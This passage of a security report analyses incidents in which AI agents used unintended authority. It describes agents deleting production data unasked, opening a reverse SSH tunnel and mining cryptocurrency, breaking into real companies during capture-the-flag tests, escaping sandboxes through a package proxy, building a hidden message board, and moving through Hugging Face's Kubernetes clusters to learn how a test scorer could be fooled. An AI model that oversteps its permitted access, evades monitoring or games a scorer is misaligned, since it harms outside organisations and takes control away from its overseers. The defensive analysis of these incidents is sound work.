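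The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required a token, which the agent found in a completely different place in the company's files, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*. The volume held production data. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds and that Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation.

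Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported an outage of more than 30 hours. The backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. Railway then recovered the data, which Crane confirmed the following Monday. Abdelwahab said that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

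PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove the web addresses of its services. But the token had account scope, the widest that Railway offers, so it worked on everything in the account. Crane said that nothing in the process of creating the token had warned him about this, and that the company would never have stored the token if it had known. Abdelwahab largely accepted this, writing that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

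Some people online replied that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it," Information Age reported. This is a weak defence because the company left the token where the agent could read it. But it accurately describes unintended authority, since nobody meant to give the agent the token, and nobody at PocketOS knew that the token could delete a database.

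A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the loss, but one meant for managing web addresses might not have. Railway's tokens can cover an account, a workspace, a project or a single environment, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe any that allow only certain actions. If the addresses belonged to the live service, even the narrowest token that could manage them might also have been able to delete the live data.

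PocketOS had also given the agent explicit safety rules, and Cursor's own instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Afterwards the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Still, the rules were only text in the model's instructions, so the token worked even when the model ignored them.

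Before the incident, people who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. In *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, Railway announced the same 48-hour delay for programs because of the PocketOS deletion. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how it presents the choice of token. Anysphere and Anthropic had made no comparable statement by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

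Abdelwahab wrote that the problem "can't happen moving forward". That is fair for instant deletion, and an undo period protects users whatever kind of token the agent finds. But it doesn't limit what a token can access, and it can't reverse a leak. Railway also offers agents a connection that leaves no token on disk. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may manage, and the tokens expire quickly. This addresses the cause more directly, though an agent could still misuse a project the user had chosen.

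### What coding agents pass on by default

The makers of coding agents filter some of what their products inherit, but they could filter more. Anthropic leaves Claude Code's sandbox off by default, and even when it is on, commands can read most of the disk. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff and students that without further settings, an approved command can reach their authentication keys.

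The sandbox also leaves credentials in the environment by default. According to Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a guide for developers, sandboxed commands inherit all of the parent process's environment variables, including any tokens. The developer has to list the ones to protect. This works well for secrets she remembers, but PocketOS had forgotten, or never knew, what its token could do, and might not have thought to list it.

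The sandbox also covers only the shell commands that Claude runs. Anthropic says that other programs Claude Code starts, such as MCP servers on the same machine, run with the developer's full access. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Companies can set it to exit instead. Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine if the developer wants one boundary around everything.

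Codex is stricter by default. Its sandbox on a developer's machine blocks network access and lets commands write only to the current project and temporary folders. Neither rule stops a command from reading a saved login, but the network rule would probably have blocked a deletion like the one at PocketOS, or at least made the agent ask first. The network rule would have been less useful against the Nx attack, because installing a package normally requires network access. The developer would have had to approve the command that ran the malware, and that command would have looked routine.

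Codex also has a setting that controls which environment variables a command receives. According to *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026), a command can start with all of the parent's variables, a minimal set or none, and a filter can then remove any whose names contain "KEY", "SECRET" or "TOKEN". The filter catches many secrets but misses those stored in variables with other names, such as DATABASE_URL, which often contains a database password. Bernstein's documentation gives it as an example of a variable whose leak could cause an incident in a live system.

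Listing the environment variables to keep is safer than guessing which ones to remove. OpenAI's *Config basics* gives an example that passes on only two: PATH, the list of folders to search for programs, and HOME, the location of the home folder. This keeps out a secret in any other variable, whatever its name. However, any tool can still use HOME to find the saved logins, so cleaning the environment does little good unless the home folder is also off limits.

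The cloud version of Codex avoids the home-folder problem because it runs in OpenAI's containers, away from the developer's machine. It has the configured secrets only during setup, but according to OpenAI, that is also when it downloads and installs the project's packages. This protects the secrets from the agent, though apparently not from a malicious package that runs code while it installs. Keeping the secrets outside the sandbox, as some newer designs do, would protect them from both.

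Better defaults for what an agent can read do not make what it writes safe. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported that agents in Cursor, Codex and two Google products could usually get around their sandboxes by writing a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or load. Codex keeps some sensitive parts of a project read-only, including the Git folder and Codex's own settings folder, but a coding agent has to be able to change most of the rest.

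## Network access nobody meant to grant

Programs on the same computer can communicate over the loopback interface, a network connection that never leaves the machine and is usually called localhost. Many services that listen only on this interface don't require a password. Their developers assume that anyone who connects already has a program running on the machine, and that this program could probably do plenty of damage without using the service.

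Some services treat a caller's place on the network as proof of identity. An agent gets the authority to use these services just by being able to connect to them, and the people who set up the agent often don't know everything it can connect to.

### A web page that counts as local

When an agent uses an outside tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), its requests are carried out by an MCP server, a program on the developer's machine or in the cloud. Anthropic publishes the MCP Inspector, a free program for testing these servers. It consists of a page in the developer's browser and a background proxy that starts the server and relays messages to it.

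The proxy starts a server by running a command, so it would run whatever command a request contained. Until version 0.14.1, it didn't check who had sent the request. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) gives this flaw a severity of 9.4 out of 10. The documentation told developers to use the Inspector only on trusted networks such as localhost. By the usual reasoning about localhost, that should have been enough.

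This reasoning fails when the developer uses a browser, because every website she visits can run code that sends requests from her machine. Browsers are supposed to keep public websites away from local services. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) explains that several major browsers failed to do this for one special address that also leads to the local machine, a gap that had existed for 19 years. If a developer opened a malicious page while the Inspector was running, the page's author could take over her computer. Tenable also found the flaw.

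Like Capital One's firewall, the browser was a confused deputy because it delivered an outsider's request to a service the outsider couldn't reach directly.

Anthropic's fix makes the proxy require a session token by default, and an unrelated web page doesn't have that token. The proxy also checks two headers, one in which the browser identifies the site a request came from and one containing the address it was meant for. According to Lumelsky, checking the sending site is enough to stop attacks from public websites. Lumelsky also praises Anthropic for changing the default, since many open-source projects only add a warning to their documentation and assume users will read it.

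The header checks do little to stop an agent on the same machine. They work because a browser reports the sending site accurately, but a program that an agent starts in a shell can put anything in a header. The remaining defense is the token, which helps only if the agent can't read it. An agent running under the developer's account may well be able to read it.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that became popular in January 2026, had the same problem and far more users. It runs on the owner's computer, connects to email, calendars and messaging apps, and acts on the owner's behalf. A component called the gateway directs the agent and can send commands to the owner's other devices, for example to run a program or use the camera. Anyone who controls the gateway can therefore use everything connected to it.

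The gateway listens only on localhost by default, and the documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. Many owners put it on the open internet anyway. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed copies on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reported more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because most of the copies Censys found still required a token for use.

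Owners who kept the gateway on localhost weren't safe either. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) showed in February that any website the owner visited could take control of the agent. The website could keep guessing the gateway's password until it found the right one, according to TechRadar's *'A human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance'*. OpenClaw's developers released a fix within 24 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *ClawJacked Bug Enables Covert AI Agent Hijacking* traces the problem to the assumption that local access is trustworthy. A separate flaw, which the developers had fixed in late January, let a malicious page steal the owner's token. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* warned that this flaw also affected gateways on localhost, because the owner's browser made the connection.

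The clearest example is an optional plugin for BlueBubbles, a messaging app, that accepted any request from localhost without checking the password. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), when the gateway ran behind a reverse proxy on the same machine, outside requests arrived over localhost, so strangers could message the agent without the password. NVD's *CVE-2026-29613* lists every version before 2026.2.12 as affected. Censys notes that many owners reportedly used one such proxy to avoid exposing the gateway, but with this plugin the proxy let outsiders reach the agent.

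*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The gateway accounted for 121 of them, more than any other component, and 54 of those were of high or critical severity. Popular new projects attract many researchers, so the total reflects that attention as much as the software's quality. But the gateway's share is what one would expect of a component that controls all the others and originally trusted local connections.

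### ROME's outgoing tunnel

A team at Alibaba trained ROME, an open-source model for agents, partly through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks in sandboxes, a program scores each attempt, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how the model also did things nobody had asked for.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of rule violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach resources on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected an intruder or a misconfigured rule for outgoing traffic, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using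 tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the tool calls that led to the traffic.

In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. SSH is a standard way to log in to another computer. A reverse tunnel lets the outside computer get in through a connection that started inside, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't prevent it. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors the team had set aside for training.

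The tasks didn't call for either activity. The developers describe both as "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, and OpenAI interpreted the o1 test similarly. The developers may be right, but they don't report who ran the computer at the other end of the tunnel, who would have received the mined currency, or how the tunnel or the mining could have raised the model's score. The logs are good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic, but much weaker evidence that the agent wanted money or wanted to escape. The published details also don't rule out that it ran somebody else's hostile code.

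Goel cites ROME as an agent that acted like an insider threat "through inherited credentials", but its developers don't mention any credentials. The agent needed only a route to the internet and powerful processors, and its runtime had both.

The developers responded by changing the training data. They sorted the incidents into categories, built practice tasks with hidden security hazards, and generated examples of an agent completing those tasks safely. This may make a repeat less likely, but stricter rules for outgoing traffic would have been more dependable, because they work regardless of why an agent opens a connection. The team's sandbox software can apply such rules to each sandbox separately, but the developers don't present this as a response to the incident or say which rules were in force when the agent opened the tunnel.

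### Four Claude models on the real internet

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a package proxy (covered in the next section). Anthropic began checking its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the break-ins.

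The review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises from an outside company, Irregular. The prompts said that the models had no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company knew. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. Anthropic had left off the safeguards that block hacking in its released models, as is standard in tests of what a model can do.

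Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a name inside a fictional company's chat application. After failing for most of the session, it searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name, whose website it could reach directly. It broke in during four runs and got access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In at least one run it also deleted a user's account. The model recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the names matched and the site was reachable from the exercise network.

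Claude Mythos 5 found credentials inside its exercise that gave it access to the real internet. It also found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist yet. The model had reasoned that publishing to the real PyPI, the public registry for Python software, would be "NOT okay", but had then persuaded itself that the internet around it was simulated. It published a malicious package on PyPI under the missing package's name. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes all belonged to security companies that inspect new packages. One leaked its owner's credentials, which the model used to get into a live database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour.

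An unreleased research model lost its target when the test system shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet through machines in the exercise that had their own internet access. It tested whether this internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It then scanned nearby addresses, assumed the systems it found were other contestants' targets, and broke into one. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

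In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by creating an address conflict. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried seven more times. Eventually it got out by the same route as the research model, entered a stranger's machine, and found a password there that gave it administrator access. It read one person's private information before it used up its token budget.

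### Anthropic's two verdicts

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this view, the models had attacked real systems because the prompt had misled them about where they were. In September, Anthropic largely took this back, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

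According to the new assessment, the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done.

Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. When the researchers replayed parts of the session with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model voiced more doubt but behaved much as before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told outright that the server was live on the public internet, and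 even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of the replays.

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so further proof of that did not change its behavior. But a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had treated being able to connect as evidence of permission, the same mistake the designers of services on localhost had made.

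The second verdict is more convincing because it rests on experiments as well as the models' own explanations, but it is still a company's study of its own products. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. The second verdict doesn't replace the first, since Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if somebody had sealed the test environments properly.

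Other developers had similar incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, and Meta has confirmed that its model entered the company's systems. Google confirmed the same about its own tests, which The Indian Express covered in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The Next Web argues that Anthropic's incidents point to a problem with the companies that supply tests rather than four separate model failures. That explains well why the models could reach the internet, but not why Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to quit while Mythos 5 spent hours trying to open an account on PyPI.

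### Anthropic's repairs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run hacking tests without internet access by default. The sandbox may connect only to the model's own API, which software uses to send requests to the model, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. Testers must verify this setup before every test. They should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test.

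Testers must also confirm that each task has a solution, for both fairness and security. A model whose target is offline tends to look for the flag somewhere else, which is how two of the four incidents began.

Anthropic also changed how prompts should describe limits. A prompt should now say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording is an instruction, so it still applies if the network turns out to be open. When the old statement proved false, it gave the models a reason to doubt that what they saw was real.

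Instructions become less effective as a session continues, though. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder was three turns old. These sessions ran for hundreds or thousands of actions, so an instruction at the beginning can't replace a network rule.

Anthropic has also built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. An existing monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. A rule that blocks outgoing connections doesn't have this weakness, because it applies regardless of the reason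 for a connection.

Anthropic's newer models behave better, but the rule is still necessary. In a simulated version of these exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks these rates are probably inflated, since the test is designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic had set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, as part of security work that mostly took place before July, but that work overlooked tests, especially those run by outside companies.

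### What a permitted destination grants

A default-deny egress rule blocks every outgoing connection that nobody has specifically allowed. Its advantage is that people notice a blocked connection much sooner than an open one, a point Saltzer and Schroeder made about permissions in general. Anthropic and Irregular did not notice their open route to the internet for months.

The strictest version allows no network access, or only the connection to the model. The agent then can't install a package, look up current documentation or contact a service. If the work is predictable, the owner can put everything the agent needs into the sandbox beforehand. The developer with the failing test can work this way, since her libraries are already on the machine. Open-ended work is much less suited to it, because nobody knows in advance what the agent will need.

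Most owners therefore add an allowlist of permitted destinations, which makes the agent far more useful but takes upkeep. Each missing entry interrupts the work, and a developer tired of interruptions may allow a whole domain when the task needs one page. Asking a person to approve each connection has a similar weakness. Goel rates human approval as highly secure but slow, and notes that people tire of approving things. Goel rates sandboxing as equally secure, with a smaller loss of autonomy.

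| Rule for outgoing traffic | What it costs | What the agent can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Open by default | Nothing until something goes wrong | Any service that accepts its connection |
| Default-deny with an allowlist | Upkeep and interrupted tasks | Whatever the listed services will do for it |
| Default-deny with only the model's API | Preparing everything in advance | The model, and whatever is already in the sandbox |

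Each entry on an allowlist lets an agent reach a destination and use whatever that destination will contact or change on the agent's behalf. If the systems it contacts pass requests on to others, the agent can reach those too. Anthropic's research model was permitted to reach only a few machines in an exercise, but those machines could reach the internet, so the model could too.

A destination can also give an agent too much access without forwarding anything. Developers allow GitHub so that they can download and upload code, and the Nx attacker used it to publish stolen credentials. A package registry allows uploads as well as downloads, and a filter that checks only domain names can't distinguish them. The owner can limit this access by running a private copy of the registry that refuses uploads. But that copy is also a program with network access, and OpenAI's models got out through a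 service of this kind. The filter that enforces the list may have flaws too, as a later section describes.

For each entry on an allowlist, the owner has to check what the destination lets an agent do and whether the task needs all of that. Knowing that the destination belongs to a reputable organisation isn't enough. If the task only needs to read, a service that fetches approved pages grants much less access than a direct connection to the same site.

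When a task needs the open internet, network rules can block little. On 4 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, but had not meant to permit everything the model did with it. A list of allowed destinations can't separate permitted actions from unauthorised ones.

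For tests like this, Anthropic plans to work with the testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the earlier incidents. But it built the monitor after studying those incidents, so this result is only modest evidence that the monitor would catch a model that misused its access in a new way.

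## The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a security test at OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could use a server inside OpenAI that had internet access and downloaded software packages for them.

OpenAI's technical report covers what the agents did in the company's own systems and in Hugging Face's. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the break-in from the victim's side. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents wrote to each other and why they acted as they did. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the other for Redwood Research, both independent AI safety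 organisations. OpenAI gave them six days on its premises and about 1,300 transcripts. Most of the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model and one of the two in the attack, to read them. They warn that its analysis probably contains errors they didn't catch.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a program using one specified flaw and retrieve a flag, as in the capture-the-flag exercises described earlier. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking, as Anthropic did in its own tests. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

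### One credential for many workloads

The package server was JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI ran on its own machines. When an agent needed a package, Artifactory fetched it from a public registry and kept a copy. This is a sensible way to supply packages to a sandbox without connecting it to the internet, but it gave the agents two kinds of authority that nobody had meant them to have.

The first came from a credential that OpenAI shared among many workloads. That credential let agents write files to Artifactory as well as download packages. The second was Artifactory's own internet connection. If agents found a way to choose which addresses it contacted, Artifactory would become a confused deputy, like Capital One's firewall.

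The agents could use the first kind of authority without exploiting a software flaw. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note on Artifactory asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began using Artifactory as a message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but the shared credential let them all write to the same place.

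The second kind did require a flaw. On 8 May, an agent with a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them. By 26 May, agents had found a server-side request forgery flaw that worked, partly with information from the message board.

On the same day, agents in a separate workload reached Hugging Face by a different route. OpenAI let some workloads read websites through a service called WebCache, which was supposed to enforce central limits. The agents found six Hugging Face access tokens exposed on the internet and used them through WebCache to create a repository and run a small relay program on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI mentions no software flaw and has found no link to the July attack. WebCache appears to have passed on requests to change data as well as requests to read it, and the tokens seem to have worked for anyone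 who had them.

### The warnings

An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access at about this time. OpenAI doesn't report any action that followed.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used the shared credential and a new flaw in Artifactory to obtain an administrator's credential. They created administrator accounts and installed plugins that let them run commands on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

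The test ran for another week, until the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found that agents had administrator access. They took the server offline, and OpenAI switched to a new one with an empty message board. OpenAI also stopped giving new workloads the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. But the managers responsible for incident response still didn't understand why the message board mattered, and security tests resumed on 7 July.

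These were reasonable fixes for the problems OpenAI knew about. But Artifactory was still connected to the internet, and every workload that needed packages could still send it requests.

### Back on the internet in two days

Agents reached a public website through the new server just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than 48 hours after it came online.

OpenAI had removed one way to write to the server, but the message board returned the same day. Agents discovered that they could leave messages in the names of folders they created in Artifactory's store of downloaded packages. According to Wijk and colleagues, this took only the permissions needed to install packages, because Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. About 1,200 agents used the main board over the next five days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

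On 9 July, two agents separately became root on the virtual machine around their sandbox. The second one tried to connect to the internet from there, but OpenAI's network rules blocked it. It then got out by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, the one server the rules had to allow. The rules otherwise worked, even against an agent that controlled its whole virtual machine.

The agents also found a more convenient place to work from, a container belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. The customer had put an application for running CyberGym, a test similar to ExploitGym, on the internet without requiring a login. Agents exploited the application and gained root inside the container, from which they could use the internet freely. Modal says its own platform and isolation were not compromised.

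The agents' motive is partly in dispute. OpenAI and Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think they were mostly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, and their account is more convincing because it draws on the agents' written reasoning. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI did not check how flags were obtained, but the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they broke into Hugging Face to look for a way to fool it.

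Many of the agents had been given tasks that probably couldn't be solved. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Two of Anthropic's incidents also began with a task the model couldn't complete.

### Secrets in a worker's environment

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset, checked that they could be used to upload files, and posted them on the board. As at PocketOS, working credentials had been left where an agent could find them, and no flaw in Hugging Face's software was involved.

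Hugging Face lets people preview datasets on its website. Programs called workers prepare the previews by opening the files users upload. The software on these workers had two serious flaws. The first let a specially made dataset read files on the worker. Early on 11 July, an agent used this flaw to make a worker return its environment variables, which included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. The agent had not yet run any code there.

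This flaw did so much damage because the worker's environment variables contained credentials. If they had contained only ordinary settings, the agents would have learned how the worker was configured but gained little new access. The agents posted the credentials on the board within half an hour, and other agents started using them.

The second flaw let a dataset run commands on the worker. An agent first used it at 16:07 UTC that day, and the agents eventually ran commands on 41 workers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

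Hugging Face used logs recovered from the base at Modal to reconstruct about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The true number may be higher, because the company's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), includes only the actions that the company could recover. The agents took 7,677 of these actions on 11 July, almost twice as many as on any other day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

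### How the agents moved through Kubernetes

The workers ran in pods on a Kubernetes cluster, whose machines are called nodes. To start a pod or read a stored secret, a person, program or node sends a request to the cluster's API server, which checks whether the requester's identity has permission.

trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* goes through Hugging Face's timeline one step at a time and finds that the agents rarely needed another software flaw once they could run commands on a worker. They used credentials that the cluster was built to accept, or permissions that somebody had already granted.

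The agents began with the node's role. The worker could get temporary credentials for that role from the cloud metadata service, and the API server accepts those credentials as proof that a request comes from the node.

The node's identity could do fairly little directly. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent that obtained it could read information about the node and its pod, but the API server refused its attempts to list more of the cluster or read stored secrets. But a node has to supply its pods with service-account tokens, so it is allowed to request them from the API server. Agents used this function to request tokens for the storage driver, the software that connects disks to pods. The API server issued the tokens, which were valid for 24 hours and gave the agents a more powerful identity than the node's.

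By default, newer versions of Kubernetes limit which services a token requested this way can be used with, but not whose token a node may request. According to trackr.live, this restriction would very likely not have stopped the agents, because almost every pod has a token for the API server, so the node would have been allowed to request one.

The storage driver had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. The agents used this permission to start a privileged pod with the node's disk attached, which gave them root access to the node. No admission controls blocked the pod. These are rules that can reject unsafe pods even when the requester has permission to create pods. According to trackr.live, the agents then ran self-restarting programs on eleven nodes. OpenAI confirms root access on at least one node.

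Software for connecting disks could start any program on any machine, perhaps partly because Kubernetes permissions are often hard to narrow. AWS says some of its own storage drivers' permissions apply to every node in a cluster, because Kubernetes can't limit them to the node where the driver runs. Those permissions are for changing a node's settings, not for creating pods, so this doesn't excuse the grant at Hugging Face. But it shows how system software can end up with rights across a whole cluster that nobody wanted it to have.

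### A connector and a signing key

The agents could now read the cluster's stored secrets, including 136 in one production entry. The secrets also included the credential for a connector, a tool for managing access to Hugging Face's clusters. Hugging Face had used the same credential in several clusters, with full administrator rights. According to Hugging Face's account, as relayed by trackr.live, an agent became administrator of two clusters within one second. OpenAI's account is slightly narrower and describes administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another.

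Either way, a single credential connected systems that were otherwise separate. OpenAI had made much the same mistake with Artifactory. Sharing one credential is less work than creating and replacing many, and it causes no visible trouble until the wrong program obtains it. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one worker to having administrator or root access in several clusters.

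The secrets also included a signing key that some of Hugging Face's services used to confirm identity. Agents could use it to write their own identity tokens, and the services they targeted accepted them. One agent used such a token to download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file.

According to trackr.live, encrypting the stored key would not have helped, because the API server decrypts a secret for anyone with permission to read it. A safer design keeps the key in a separate service that signs tokens but never releases the key. That service also has to check what it signs, or an intruder can ask it to sign a token with a false identity.

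The agents used other secrets to access Hugging Face's private network and source code. One secret let them connect their base at Modal to the network as though the base belonged to the company. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the security tests, and that it found no tampering with public models or datasets.

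| Step | Software flaw | Authority already there |
|---|---|---|
| First message board, May | None | A shared credential that could write files |
| First route out through Artifactory, May | Request forgery in Artifactory | Artifactory's internet connection |
| Administrator access to Artifactory, June | A faulty check on tokens | The shared credential |
| Second message board, July | None | Package permissions that also allowed new folders |
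| Second route out, July | New flaws in Artifactory | Artifactory's internet connection |
| Base at Modal | A flaw in a customer's application | Access without a login |
| Hugging Face accounts | None | Exposed user tokens |
| Worker's credentials | Datasets could read local files | Secrets in environment variables |
| Commands on workers | Datasets could run commands | The worker's place inside the production cluster |
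| Storage driver's identity | None | The node's role and its right to request tokens |
| Root on a node | None | The driver's right to create pods anywhere |
| Other clusters | None | One administrator credential shared between them |
| Forged identities | None | A signing key among the cluster's secrets |
| Source code | None | Keys to the private network and the repositories |

All fourteen of these steps used authority that was already there, and six also needed a software flaw. The agents used the flaws mostly to get from one organisation's systems into another's, and needed hardly any inside Hugging Face's clusters.

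### What held

The node role's narrow permissions stopped the GPT-5.6 Sol agent that tried to use them directly. They followed least privilege quite well, and other agents got past them only because a node could also request tokens for more powerful identities. A common difficulty with permissions is that an identity that can do little itself may still be able to obtain one that can do a lot, so anyone reviewing a role has to check the permissions of the identities it can obtain as well as its own.

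A control on Hugging Face's source code also worked, at least in part. Agents obtained an identity that could change code in a few internal repositories, and one agent used it to propose a change. The proposal triggered an automatic job that contacted an outside address, so some of the agent's code ran. But a rule prevented malicious edits to the scripts that build Hugging Face's software, and the company closed the proposal without adopting it.

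The July repairs at OpenAI blocked the old route to administrator access on Artifactory. The agents tried to regain that access on 9 July but failed, and succeeded only on 13 July, using another new flaw.

The attack slowed partly because a large share of the agents, including some of the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Nobody has explained why, though Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. Its monitoring system had connected the signs of an intrusion but hadn't marked them as urgent or alerted the on-call team, and the worst of the attack took place over a weekend.

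OpenAI took longer to notice, until an alert on 19 July led it to agents that were attacking its own systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its systems, which helped the companies realise that they were investigating the same incident. This detail appears in a timeline that Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, compiled from a talk OpenAI gave.

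### What each company removed

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. By then it had closed the two routes through the dataset software, rebuilt the affected nodes, replaced the stolen credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. It had also added stricter admission controls and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

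Admission controls look like the most useful of the lasting changes, because they can block a privileged pod even if another program has permission to create pods anywhere. Replacing a stolen credential is necessary, but the new one has the same permissions as the old unless someone also narrows them. According to trackr.live, replacing a signing key doesn't immediately invalidate forged tokens, because services may trust a saved copy of the old key for hours.

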